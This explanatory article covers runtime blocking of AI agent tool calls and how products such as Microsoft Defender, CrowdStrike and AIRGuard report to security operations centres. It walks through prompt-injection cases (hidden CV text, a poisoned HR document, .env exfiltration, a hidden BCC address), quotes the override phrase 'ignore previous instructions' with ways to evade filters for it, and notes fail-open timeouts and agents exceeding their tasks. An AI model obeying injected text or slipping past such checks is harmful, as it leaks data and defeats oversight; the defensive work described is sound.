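# Automated blocking of suspicious AI agent actions and its integration with security operations

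## What does it mean to block an AI agent's action, and who is told?

Automated blocking of AI agent actions developed into a commercial technology in 2025 and 2026, as companies gave language models access to their email, files and internal software. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. Blocking an action means examining a step the agent is about to take, such as sending an email, and refusing it if it looks malicious. The person using the agent gets a notice. A record also goes to the company's security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors its systems and handles security incidents, because whoever was behind a stopped attack may also be trying others.

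Most firms that sell these products already sold other security software, and most public information about the products comes from the firms themselves. Microsoft, which sells its security products under the name Defender, has published more than its rivals about how its version works.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software called a harness runs it in a loop and carries out its tool calls. The harness passes the user's prompt to the model with a list of the available tools. The model produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with specific inputs, such as "send email" with a recipient, a subject and a body. The harness runs the function and adds the result, called the tool response, to the text the model works from. The model then produces its next step, and the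 loop can repeat many times before the user sees anything.

According to Microsoft's documentation for its endpoint product (an endpoint is a laptop, desktop or server), Defender inspects three points in this loop: the user's prompt, the tool call before it runs, and the tool response afterwards. Only the tool call acts on the outside world. The prompt and the response matter because they can bring in text from an attacker.

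Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, to make it act for an attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides text in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may well comply. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's input to the database in a form that it can never interpret as a command.

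Nothing equivalent exists for a language model. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words, and predicts the next one. The recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV arrive in the same sequence, and no boundary inside the model separates them. Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to prioritize genuine instructions or by marking untrusted passages as data. David C thinks it very possible that no measure will ever rule out an attack, and he advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection.

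David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without those privileges can induce to act on their behalf. An attacker can do this to an agent by planting hidden text, without a password or a break-in, because the agent already holds the permissions and uses them in the ordinary way. The damage depends on the agent's tools. David C puts the worst case at whatever the attacker could do with direct access to them.

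An AI agent on an employee's laptop can do a great deal, because it runs with the employee's own privileges. Microsoft's documentation describes a coding agent that fetches a project's web page to answer a question. Hidden text on the page instructs the agent to read the local .env file, where developers commonly keep passwords and keys, and to post its contents to an outside address. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) describes a ChatGPT desktop agent that has no cloud permissions of its own but can use an Amazon cloud account on the same machine to reach stored data, servers, an encryption key and another AI agent. *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (PYMNTS) gives the example of an agent that pays a vendor twice under a real login, which looks to the company's security tools like an authorised user doing an authorised task.

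If nobody can reliably clean the text, and the permissions are genuine, an obvious place to step in is between the request and its execution. An inline check runs at that point and can stop the action, but it has limits. David C wants designers to concentrate on restricting what the system can do at all, using ordinary software rules that do not depend on a model's judgement. Microsoft's endpoint check instead scans for signs of prompt injection, which lowers the chance that an attack gets through but does not reduce what the agent can do.

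### What a security operations centre works from

A SOC works largely from records that software collects and from alerts, which flag suspected threats for an analyst to review. Much of this data comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which is installed on laptops and servers. EDR records activity such as which programs start and which files they open, and it can stop a program it recognises as harmful.

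A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects logs from many sources, including EDR. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains that it compares these logs with a baseline of normal activity and a set of rules, then generates alerts about activity that looks unusual for a human team to investigate. A SIEM can only analyse the logs it receives. The guide gives the hypothetical example of an organisation that collects logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, which manage user accounts, and so can't see what happens on the other two. An agent platform that sends no logs leaves a similar gap.

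Extended detection and response (XDR) joins related detections from endpoints, email, user accounts and cloud services into a single case, called an incident, so that an analyst can review them together instead of as separate alerts. SIEM and XDR products are becoming less distinct. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes an "integrated SOC" that puts SIEM and XDR functions in the same place.

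Agents do not fit easily into this arrangement. Shteinberg, who writes for Microsoft and is promoting its remedy, points out that a local agent runs as an ordinary process, which leaves an analyst little evidence of what it was doing or why. An EDR record may show that a program opened a file of passwords, but it won't include the web page that led the program to do so, which is what an investigator most needs to see.

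### The HR chatbot, from hidden text to analyst

Microsoft's stock example is an HR chatbot that a hidden prompt has tricked into sending out confidential salary information (Cohen, 2025, *Protect Copilot Studio AI Agents in Real Time with Microsoft Defender*). The chatbot runs on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no programming. Cohen describes the case in one sentence, so the following details are illustrative. An employee asks the chatbot about parental leave, and the chatbot retrieves a document in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. The model treats the instruction as part of its task and produces a tool call to email the salary file to an outside address.

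Before the tool runs, Copilot Studio sends the planned call and the conversation so far to Defender for a verdict. Defender flags the call as suspicious and blocks it, so no email leaves the company. The agent stops work, and the employee, who had only asked about parental leave, sees a notice that the request was refused because of a security risk. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* says users are told that "their message was blocked".

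Meanwhile, Defender raises an alert in the portal where the SOC works and starts searching for related signals in email, endpoints, user accounts, applications and cloud services. In this case, it might find the message that delivered the doctored document, or an odd sign-in to the account that uploaded it. An analyst who opens the resulting incident still needs to find out who planted the text, whether other agents have read the same document, and whether somebody has tried this before with different wording.

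Cohen says that most single alerts like this need no immediate intervention, because the unsafe action has already failed, and that the SOC mainly needs to know when somebody is persistently targeting the company. This is a reasonable way to ration analysts' time if the blocks are correct. But if Defender had blocked a legitimate payroll email instead, the mistake could have gone unnoticed because nobody opened the alert.

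Blocking an action and alerting the SOC are separate functions, and either can happen without the other. Microsoft warns in its set-up instructions that if an administrator has not switched on the Microsoft 365 connector, Defender still blocks suspicious activity but no alerts or incidents appear in the portal. The security team is then unaware of an attack that the employee knows about. On endpoints, a company can choose to receive alerts without blocking. Defender's audit mode records a flagged action and raises an alert but lets the action continue, while block mode stops it. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode to see how accurate the detections are before they interrupt people's work, although a real attack during this trial period would go through.

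According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio gives the administrators who run the agents their own log of every exchange with the outside checking system. They can use it to find agents that attackers are probing or to judge how well the checking system performs.

### Attackers, users and agents that overreach

The attacker in the HR example is outside the conversation. Microsoft calls this a cross prompt injection attack, as distinct from a user prompt injection attack, in which the attacker is the person typing. An employee might, for example, order the same chatbot to disregard its rules and email him his colleagues' salaries. The tool call could look much the same in both cases, but the investigations differ. When the instructions come from a planted document, the analyst has to find the document and trace its origin, and the employee is a bystander. A malicious user is already a suspect with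 a name and a company account. That user also learns from the on-screen notice that this attempt has failed and that he should try another. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to get an injection right, and therefore suggests that defenders watch for failed tool calls as an early sign. This is a good argument for telling the SOC about failed attacks.

An agent may exceed its task without an attacker's involvement, as with the vendor paid twice. SentinelOne, an endpoint security firm, claims that the risk is as likely to come from an approved agent straying from its task as from an attacker. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents* (2026) reports the claim but gives no supporting figures, and SentinelOne has a product to sell. Still, the possibility is real. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI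 agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which agents reached other companies' production systems, though those agents were under evaluation and not in workplace use.

A check that searches for malicious text is little help here, because there may be none to find. The system has to compare the action with the task the user set, or with a company policy on what agents may do, which must already exist. Sysdig, a cloud security firm, sells a product that uses policies to decide whether to allow an action, hold it until the user approves, or block it. At the start of 2026, few companies left that decision to software. PYMNTS cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. When asked about agents that go beyond their assigned work, 11% reported automatic blocking, 38% said the action waits for human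 approval, and 24% said they only record it.

### From preview to general release

Microsoft announced Defender's check for Copilot Studio agents on 8 September 2025, as a preview due to reach all customers within two days. On 30 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of Defender blocking in the tool gateway of Agent 365, its system for managing a company's agents. A tool gateway is a server that passes tool calls between agents and their tools. Agent 365 became generally available on 1 May, when Microsoft (2026) also promised a June preview of runtime blocking for coding agents. That preview came on 2 June for Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. It relied on hooks, which are fixed points in the harness where outside software can inspect and stop a step. Miller (2026), in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, an analyst's report from outside Microsoft,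 called the range of protected agents "narrow but important". CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026) says that the company, a rival of Microsoft in endpoint security, offered its own checks for those two products on 30 July. On 1 September CrowdStrike introduced a broader product, Falcon Guardian, with an AI gateway that EconoTimes' *Falcon Guardian Adds Runtime Controls to CrowdStrike’s AI Security Tools* (2026) describes as pre-beta at the time. In October SentinelOne unveiled its agent product, and Microsoft announced discovery of 60 types of local agent and controls that adjust an agent's permissions as its behaviour changes, as reported in JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes de IA* (2026). CrowdStrike added a "kill switch" on 3 November. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises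 an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* says that it lets security teams terminate an agent, keep it from restarting and cut off its network access. CrowdStrike (2026) more cautiously describes quick control over access to AI models and a foundation for coordinated containment. Sysdig's product became generally available the same week. At its Ignite conference on 17 November Microsoft made runtime protection for local agents generally available on Windows. Microsoft's *defender news* lists OpenClaw and the chat function of ChatGPT Desktop among the agents covered, along with Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. A week later Alspach (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Tools Of 2026*, also listed Cisco, which grants agents permissions task by task, and Netskope, which has a broker that controls the traffic between agents and their tools.

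## Where is an agent's action checked before it runs?

Before a tool call takes effect, it passes through the harness, often a network and the server that offers the tool, and finally an operating system that opens the file or connection. A company can put an inline check at any of these stages. Where it puts the check depends largely on who runs the harness.

Copilot Studio agents run on Microsoft's servers, where customers can't install security software, so the platform sends each planned tool call to a security service over the web and waits for an answer. A coding agent runs on an employee's laptop, which the company controls, so the company's security software can use hooks in the harness. Tool gateways and operating-system monitoring work from outside the harness. A gateway checks requests on their way to the tools, while operating-system monitoring covers the files, programs and connections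 that the agent uses on the computer.

### A web call from the agent platform

Copilot Studio has built-in protection against prompt injection, and a company can add an outside check as an extra layer. Microsoft calls this "bring your own protection". The company can write its own checking service, use Defender, or buy a service from another vendor. All three connect through the same interface, a published format for the requests Copilot Studio sends and the replies it accepts.

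To set this up, an administrator registers an application in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and sign-ins. The registration lets the agent prove its identity to the service without a stored password. The administrator then enters the service's web address in the settings for an environment, a workspace that holds some of the company's agents. Copilot Studio won't save the settings if it can't connect. The service provides an address called "validate" for testing the connection, which receives an empty request and confirms that the service is working.

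The checks go to a second address, "analyze-tool-execution". According to Microsoft's developer guide, the agent contacts it every time it is about to call a tool. This applies only to agents that use generative orchestration, in which the model picks its tools as the conversation develops. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, a set-up guide for its own checking service, explains that older "classic" agents instead follow topics and fixed sequences of actions that a person wrote in advance. Copilot Studio does not consult the outside service for classic agents.

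Each request has four parts, which Microsoft illustrates with an agent about to send an email. In the table, "planner" is Microsoft's term for the part of the agent that selects the next tool.

| Part of the request | Contents | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|---|
| `plannerContext` | The user's message, the planner's stated reason for choosing the tool, recent chat history, and the outputs of earlier tools | A user who wants to email a customer, and the one address that a look-up tool found |
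| `toolDefinition` | The tool's name and description, and the inputs and outputs it can have | "Send email", with fields for a recipient and a BCC recipient |
| `inputValues` | The values the agent is about to pass to the tool | The customer's address, and a second address that begins with "hacker" |
| `conversationMetadata` | IDs for the agent, the user, the conversation and the current step of the plan | Placeholder IDs, and a field showing that the agent is published |

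In the example, a user types "Send an email to the customer" and, when the agent asks which customer, answers John Doe. The agent uses a tool to look up John Doe's email address and gets a single result. It then prepares a call to "Send email" with the customer's address in the "to" field, as the user wanted, and a stranger's address in the BCC field. The stranger would get a copy without the customer knowing.

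Nobody in the conversation asked for a second recipient, and no earlier tool produced the address. The planner's stated reason, "User wants to notify customer", is true but explains only one of the two addresses. A service that compares the inputs with the rest of the request can find the unexplained address. The request contains no hidden instruction that would explain the second address, so a service that only searched the text for signs of prompt injection would flag nothing.

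In the sample reply, the service sets `blockAction`, the only required field, to true, and Copilot Studio skips the tool. The service can add a `reasonCode`, a number from the provider's own list (112 in the sample), and a `reason` in plain language. An optional diagnostics field records which input caused the block and its value. The reason in the sample is a "noncompliant email address in the BCC field". That wording suggests a company rule about permitted recipients, which a service could apply without establishing that someone had hijacked the agent.

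The service can only accept or refuse the whole call. It can't delete the BCC address and let the email go to John Doe, so if it refuses the call, the customer doesn't get the email either. CrowdStrike's product also has rules that alter data instead of blocking it, for instance by masking part of a message. CrowdStrike warns its customers that Copilot Studio can't accept the altered version, so these rules only produce a report and the original request goes through. An administrator who brings such a rule over from another product could easily assume it still protects the data.

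Microsoft's specification requires each request to include the user's message, the tool definition, the input values and the metadata. The planner's reason, the chat history, earlier tool outputs and details of the user are optional, so the amount of context can vary between requests. A request can also identify the trigger that started the agent. The metadata includes a field showing whether the agent is a published version, which a service could use to treat a developer's test differently from an agent that employees rely on.

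All this context has to leave the platform before anybody can check it. In the HR chatbot case, the earlier tool outputs might include the salary file, so the company would be sending a security vendor the data it wanted to protect. Microsoft warns that an outside provider may handle data under policies different from Microsoft's and may process or store it in another region. Customers are responsible for making sure the provider's terms meet their regulatory requirements, and can disconnect the service at any time.

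### When the service does not answer in time

Copilot Studio expects the service checking the action to reply in less than 1,000 milliseconds. Microsoft tells developers that if no reply arrives in that time, the agent runs the tool as if the service had answered "allow".

That one second presumably has to cover network travel to and from the service as well as the analysis, which leaves little time for slow methods such as having a large language model reason through a long conversation. Each tool call also adds its own wait, so an agent that makes ten calls to answer one question could take nearly ten seconds longer in the worst case.

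Failing open keeps agents working when the security service has a fault. The danger is that employees probably won't notice the protection has gone, because the agents look just the same. If the service took 1.1 seconds to decide that the HR chatbot's email was malicious, the chatbot would already have sent the salary file.

A check that fails closed blocks the tool call when the security service doesn't respond. This protects the salary file during an outage, but it also means a fault at one security vendor could stop all of a company's Copilot Studio agents from using their tools. The employee who asked about parental leave would be refused an answer even though her question was harmless. If this happened often, the company might well turn the check off.

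The better setting depends on what the agent can do. A company might accept a few unchecked calls from an agent that looks up meeting rooms, but none from one that pays suppliers. Administrators choose the error behaviour in an environment's threat-detection settings, so a company could keep its riskier agents in an environment that fails closed and the others in one that fails open. An agent that both looks up meeting rooms and pays suppliers would still have a single setting for both tasks.

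Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about whether administrators can choose what happens when the service responds late or with an error. The developer guide mentions only the default, in which the tool runs. The administrator set-up guide, published as a preview document, lists two options, "Allow the agent to respond" (the default) and "Block the query", but a later note in the same guide repeats that the agent goes ahead with the tool after one second. CrowdStrike tells its customers that Copilot Studio applies whichever option the administrator has selected. This is probably correct, and Microsoft may have left older wording in place when it added the choice. A company that depends on "Block the query" should still test it with a service that answers too late.

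### Three products on the same interface

Two security products can receive the same request from Copilot Studio and examine different parts of it. CrowdStrike's collector receives everything in the table but analyses only the tool's name and inputs, which it compares with the customer's policy. CrowdStrike says this is because Copilot Studio contacts the service after the user has submitted the prompt and the model has responded with a tool call. The collector also logs the user's latest message, the conversation history and the tool inputs so that an analyst can read them later. Customers can keep conversation text out of the log by choosing to store only the metadata.

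In the BCC example, CrowdStrike's collector would have the two addresses and the name of the tool. It could stop the email if the company had a rule against outside addresses in the BCC field. It could not distinguish this email from one in which the user had asked the agent to copy in an outside accountant, because the two differ only in the conversation. But the narrower check doesn't depend on text that an attacker may have written to mislead it, and an administrator can predict which calls a rule will stop.

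Palo Alto Networks, another large security vendor, describes the same connection in *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* as a way to assess users' prompts. It says that its service analyses details of the prompts for malicious intent and tells Copilot Studio to block those that fail. It supplies a test prompt that is always blocked, so that customers can confirm the connection works. If the service judged prompts alone, as this description implies, it would have no reason to block the innocent prompt in Microsoft's example, "Send an email to the customer".

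Microsoft says less about which fields Defender relies on. It says Defender inspects tool invocations before the agent runs any action, and it calls what Defender finds suspicious a "prompt". Buyers can't tell from the words "works with Copilot Studio" what a product reads, so they would need to ask the vendor.

### Hooks in a local agent's harness

On a laptop, the harness and the security software run on the same machine, so the check doesn't require a web call from a remote platform. When the harness reaches a hook, it passes the relevant data to the security software, which can allow or block the step. Defender for Endpoint uses hooks to inspect the prompt, the planned tool call and the tool response.

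In the example of the coding agent that fetches a web page with a hidden order to leak the .env file, Defender first scans the developer's question, which is harmless. It then scans the request to fetch the page, which is also harmless because reading documentation is an ordinary part of the job. When the page comes back with the hidden text, Defender detects the injection and blocks the action before any data leaves the device, according to Microsoft. If Defender had missed the injection, it could still have blocked the attack when the agent called a tool to open the .env file, or when the agent tried to send the contents away.

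Copilot Studio's interface has no equivalent to the third point. It contacts the security service before a tool runs, never immediately after. A poisoned document therefore reaches the service only as an earlier tool output attached to the agent's next planned call. This may make little difference for stopping an email, because sending one is itself a tool call, which the service checks first. But a check on the response can catch the poisoned text before the model has produced anything from it, and it shows the analyst which page or file the text came from.

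Microsoft stresses that each scan is a quick check at one point in the loop and that Defender does not use its hooks to monitor the agent's process continuously. It describes the added delay as minimal but gives no figure. Developers can use their agents as before. Microsoft also says the method catches injections from any source, including files, web pages, code repositories and tool output. This claim covers where Defender looks for injections but not how often it recognises them.

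Defender for Endpoint can still record what an agent does on a machine when hooks are missing, but later and with less context, according to pisinger's *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, a post on a personal blog. He points out that antivirus software traditionally looks for malicious files, and a prompt injection usually isn't one. Without a hook, the security software can't read the hidden text before the agent acts on it.

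Defender can only use hooks that the agent's maker has provided, and Microsoft's set-up instructions require native support for hooks. Microsoft's list of supported agents grew from two in June 2026 to at least four by November, including OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that runs on the user's own computer.

Microsoft Defender can find many more agents than it can inspect in this way. The local agents it discovers include Cursor, Windsurf, Gemini CLI, Claude Desktop and several versions of OpenAI's Codex. For each one, it shows the security team who is using the agent, which services the agent connects to, and whether the user has switched on "auto-approve", a setting that lets the agent act without asking first. This helps the team decide which agents to allow on company laptops, but an agent can be listed without anything checking its tool calls.

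Administrators can switch on the protection with a single command in PowerShell, the Windows command language. The setting can be disabled, audit or block. Companies with many laptops can distribute the command as a script through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. The protection requires Defender's antivirus to be running in active mode. Tamper protection, another Defender feature, prevents unauthorised changes to the setting. This is especially important here because a local agent can run commands with the user's privileges, and hidden text might otherwise cause it to turn off the check.

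According to Trent, who writes a newsletter on Microsoft security, Defender can also examine a local agent through network inspection, which administrators can use alongside the events from the agent's hooks or instead of them.

Other vendors can use the same hooks. Cisco's DefenseClaw has connectors for nine agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. In OpenClaw, it installs a plugin that uses the `before_tool_call` hook and can hold an action until a person approves it. Customers can start by only observing, then turn on enforcement, and add human approval where they need it. DefenseClaw combines the plugin with a gateway that carries the agent's traffic, so one product can use both placements. Cisco says the tool doesn't prove that an agent is free of risk.

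### Tool gateways

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol, such as access to a calendar, a customer database or a payment system. Any agent that supports MCP can use the server.

A tool gateway receives the agent's request before the MCP server does and has it checked. If the request passes, the gateway forwards it to the server and returns the response to the agent. This requires no hook inside the agent. Because requests arrive in a standard format, one gateway can serve agents from several makers.

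Microsoft says that Defender integrates with Agent 365 when a company enables its Agent 365 licence. When an agent attempts an action, the gateway notifies Defender through a webhook, a web request sent automatically when an event occurs. Microsoft (2026) describes the protection as "near real-time", which could suggest a slight delay, but also says that Defender blocks malicious actions before they execute.

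According to Trent, the gateway handles two groups of tools. One is Work IQ, a set of Microsoft MCP servers that let agents work with Microsoft 365 data such as emails, calendar entries and files. The other is the MCP servers that the company itself has registered with Agent 365. Defender evaluates both the tool calls and the responses, as it does on laptops. Calls that do not go through the gateway are not checked there, so a company has to register its tool servers and make sure its agents use them. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* reports that the protection is also available for supported third-party and local agents that the company has brought into Agent 365.

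A default rule records suspicious actions by all agents but doesn't block them. To block actions, an administrator writes a custom rule, chooses which agents and types of threat it covers, and can exclude particular agents. The threats Trent lists include tool calls that leak passwords or keys, and communication with untrusted internet domains. A company could start by blocking only tool calls that leak passwords, and only for the agents that handle its source code. Trent recommends beginning with threats that Defender can identify with high confidence and widening the rules gradually.

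Work IQ also shows why a tool's inputs can matter more than its name. The tool in Copilot Studio's example is called "Send email", which makes its purpose obvious, but Work IQ offers ten general-purpose tools with names such as `fetch`, `create_entity` and `do_action`. To look for emails that agents have sent, Trent searches for general tools like `do_action` with inputs that mention `sendMail`. A rule that relied on the tool's name couldn't distinguish sending an email from many other operations.

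Gateways are also available from outside Microsoft's commercial products. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a study of which agent actions security controls actually check, lists about a dozen, including agentgateway and Envoy AI Gateway. It also describes Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which applies fixed policies to every tool call, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same decision. The toolkit also scans tool definitions, which is sensible because the model reads them when it chooses a tool, and an attacker could hide instructions in them. Fixed policies resemble the ordinary software rules that David C asks designers to rely on. Their weakness is that somebody has to write them and think of the dangerous cases beforehand.

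### Monitoring and limits in the operating system

Any agent on a laptop or server, with or without hooks, must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start a program or make a network connection. On Linux, security tools can observe these operations with eBPF, a technology for running small programs safely inside the kernel.

Most such tools only keep a record, but some can intervene. Toyoda and colleagues tested one called ActPlane, which enforces policies for agents in the kernel. When an agent in their test tried to start a prohibited program, ActPlane killed the program as it launched. This is a full inline check, but it takes effect much later than Copilot Studio's web call. By the time ActPlane acted, the harness had already accepted the tool call and begun to carry it out.

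Kernel-level evidence differs from what is available at a gateway or in the harness. For example, when an agent uses a tool called `read_file` to open a data file, a gateway receives the tool's name and the file path the agent supplied. A hook in the harness can add the session's context. The kernel records which process opened the file and which process started that one. This is reliable evidence that the file was opened, but it doesn't include the user's request. AgentSight, a Linux tool, tries to recover some of the missing context by matching kernel events with the traffic between the agent and its model.

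Toyoda and colleagues compared the placements and concluded that no single control both covers a broad range of an agent's actions and takes the agent's task into account. They recommend combining controls at several layers.

The operating system can also limit an agent in advance, without judging each action. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which Microsoft released as an early preview for Windows. A developer sets out what an agent may do, and Windows enforces those limits while the agent runs. Process isolation runs model-written code in a separate environment with restricted access to files and the network. GitHub Copilot CLI already uses process isolation. Session isolation separates the agent from the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse, and gives it its own identity so that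 its activity can be distinguished from the user's. Microsoft also plans to offer small virtual machines for riskier work, such as running untrusted code.

These limits work without recognising an attack. If the coding agent's environment doesn't include the .env file, the hidden text on the web page can't make the agent read that file, however cleverly the attacker has worded the text. The HR chatbot is harder to protect this way. If its job includes reading staff records and sending emails, an environment that lets it do that job also lets it email the salary file, so something still has to decide whether that email is legitimate.

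## How does the system decide that an action is suspicious?

Agents routinely email files, so the choice of tool rarely shows by itself whether an attack is under way. A security product has to judge the call from other evidence, such as the text the agent has read, the inputs it is passing to the tool, what the user asked for, how the agent normally behaves, and what it did a few steps earlier. Each kind of evidence needs its own method of analysis, and many products use several methods.

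Microsoft has said little about which methods Defender uses. It says Defender evaluates the "intent and destination" of every action, which it could do with a fixed rule, a trained classifier or a language model. In January 2026, Microsoft described three attacks on Copilot Studio agents, inspired by techniques its researchers had observed or saw emerging. These examples give a better idea of what information is available to a check.

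### Three attacks on Copilot Studio agents

A finance agent handles every message in a company's invoice mailbox. It copies payment details into a customer database, emails a confirmation to the sender, and answers questions about refunds and payment terms from a policy file. An outsider sends an email that looks like an invoice but contains hidden instructions for the agent to search its knowledge base for unrelated sensitive information and send back the results.

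Copilot Studio submits knowledge searches for checking as well as tool calls, so it contacts Defender before the search. Its request to Defender includes the search terms and details of the email that started the agent. Defender blocks the search, so the agent retrieves nothing it could leak. No employee typed a request, and the email is both the agent's task and the attack. Comparing the search with the email would prove little, because the search follows the email's instructions. The check needs another standard, such as the agent's standing instructions, which limit the agent to invoices and basic finance questions.

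In another of Microsoft's scenarios, an agent summarises documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and emails the action items to the relevant people. A malicious employee adds instructions to a document he is allowed to edit. The instructions tell the agent to open transactions.pdf, a file that the agent can access but he can't, and email its contents to a domain he controls. Defender blocks the email, but only after the agent has read the file. Reading SharePoint files is part of the agent's job, so the email's destination is a much stronger sign of trouble. Microsoft credits the detection to Microsoft Threat Intelligence, its research on attackers and their methods. Microsoft may therefore have already known that the domain was malicious, though it doesn't say so. A newly registered domain would be harder to detect.

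In the remaining scenario, a company has put a support chatbot on its public website, without a sign-in, and given it a knowledge base that includes customer details. An attacker plants no text but questions the chatbot to find out what tools and information it has, planning to extract the data afterwards. Defender recognises the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls. A real customer might also ask what a chatbot can do, so the series of questions is stronger evidence than any single question.

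Defender succeeds in all three scenarios, but Microsoft wrote them to explain its product, so they don't show how often it succeeds against real attackers.

### Searching text for instructions

The most direct method is to search the text that reaches the agent for instructions that shouldn't be there. This works on a prompt, a web page or a tool's response, and doesn't require any knowledge of the user's task. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* describes an open collection of more than 400 detection rules for agents. Each rule specifies a pattern, the field to search for it (such as the model's input or a tool call's arguments), and test cases for checking that the rule works.

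Zenity, a security company that built a monitoring agent as an alternative to such rules, gives the example of a rule that searches for the phrase "ignore previous instructions". An attacker can evade it by replacing a few letters with lookalike characters or by writing "disregard" instead of "ignore". The rule also flags a harmless sentence that warns readers about messages containing the phrase.

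OpenClaw PRISM, a security layer for OpenClaw agents, scores text for suspicious features (Li, 2026). It first cleans up the text, for instance by removing invisible characters and converting variant forms of letters to a standard form. It then adds points for features such as phrases that override instructions, requests for credentials, and signs of disguised text. If a tool's response scores as suspicious, PRISM can send it to a separate scanner. The scanner immediately labels the worst-scoring text malicious and can send the rest to a language model, whose answer it combines with the score.

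This arrangement keeps the slow language model away from most of the traffic. But the model receives only the tool responses that the pattern rules flag as suspicious, so it may never see a well-disguised instruction. The clean-up also doesn't undo every disguise. PRISM uses a standard method called NFKC, which turns full-width letters into ordinary ones but doesn't change a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one. PRISM might still catch that letter through other signs of disguise.

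A trained classifier replaces the list of phrases with a statistical model that has learned from examples of attacks and harmless text. It can recognise wording that nobody put on a list. It outputs a probability, so somebody has to choose the threshold at which to block. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

### Rules about tools, inputs and destinations

Fixed rules can apply to the action itself, whatever text led to it. They need the tool's name, its inputs, and a policy written in advance. PRISM applies these rules just before each tool call. It can reject a command that starts a program outside an approved list or nests one command inside another, and refuse access to protected files and private network addresses. It also searches outgoing messages for text formatted like a password or key. In the SharePoint case, a rule that let the agent email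 only company addresses would have stopped the leak even if nobody had recognised the attacker's domain.

Writing such a rule requires knowing what each tool does, and a tool's description may be misleading. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested a policy on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools. The variants kept the original descriptions and visible functions but did something extra, such as sending database records to an outside server. The researchers gave the policy progressively more evidence about each tool, starting with its description, then adding the operating-system calls it made, its effects in a mock environment, and finally its source code.

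When the policy had everything except the source code, it rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the eight harmless ones, though it restricted all the harmless ones. When it also had the source code, it rejected a seventh malicious tool but also two harmless ones. One was a terminal controller that could run programs and capture the screen. These abilities are alarming, but a terminal controller needs at least some of them to be useful.

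### Comparing the action with the user's task

A list of permitted recipients is of little use for an agent that writes to new people every day. The system can instead check whether the action fits the task. One way is to give a second language model the user's request and the planned tool call, and have it judge whether one follows from the other. In the BCC example, the second model could flag the stranger's address even if nobody had written a rule about BCC fields.

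The judging model needs the user's request, which a tool gateway or an operating-system monitor may not have. The model is also vulnerable to prompt injection if it reads a poisoned document. Withholding the document prevents this, but the model may then be unable to tell whether a surprising address came from a legitimate look-up or from an attacker.

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIRGuard* that an attacker's text can also make a harmful action look relevant to the task. A document might describe an outside web address as an "audit" endpoint, so that sending a report there seems to be part of the job. They call it "authority confusion" when an agent treats something it has read as permission to act. Their system, AIRGuard, lets a document inform the agent's reasoning, but only the user's task, trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action with outside effects.

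AIRGuard converts each tool call into a standard description that covers the capability it uses, its target, its expected effect and the source that prompted it. It compares this description with a record of the agent's current authority, including who granted it, what it covers and when it expires. A single step can have less authority than the whole task but never more. For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates the risk. This estimate can lead to stricter treatment, but it can't authorise an action that the user or the policy has not authorised.

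In one test case, a script for packaging an agent's skill files (reusable instructions and code) also removed safety instructions from another file. The agent had authority to read, write and respond but not to run programs, so AIRGuard blocked the script without needing to analyse it. MELON, a rival defence, repeats the agent's step with the user's request hidden, on the assumption that a tool call that appears both times probably came from text the agent retrieved. It let the script run because the call depended on the user's request and the harm was inside the script. AIRGuard's stricter approach also prevented the agent from packaging the files.

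Qin and colleagues measured how AIRGuard affects both attacks and harmless tasks on two benchmarks. On AgentTrap, which tests attacks through skills and helper files, AIRGuard cut the success rate of attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%. The share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell only from 88% to 84%. On DTAP-150, which covers workplace tasks in fields such as finance, law and telecoms, successful attacks with GPT-5.4-mini fell from 22% to 4%, but completed harmless tasks fell more than on AgentTrap, from 86% to 75%. When the researchers put the same policy in the model's prompt without enforcing it, 17% of attacks still succeeded, so most of the protection came from the check outside the model.

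AIRGuard's remaining failures on AgentTrap were mostly attacks it did not recognise. With GPT-5.4-mini, eight attacks succeeded, and in five of them AIRGuard allowed the decisive action because it looked compatible with the task.

### Baselines of normal behaviour

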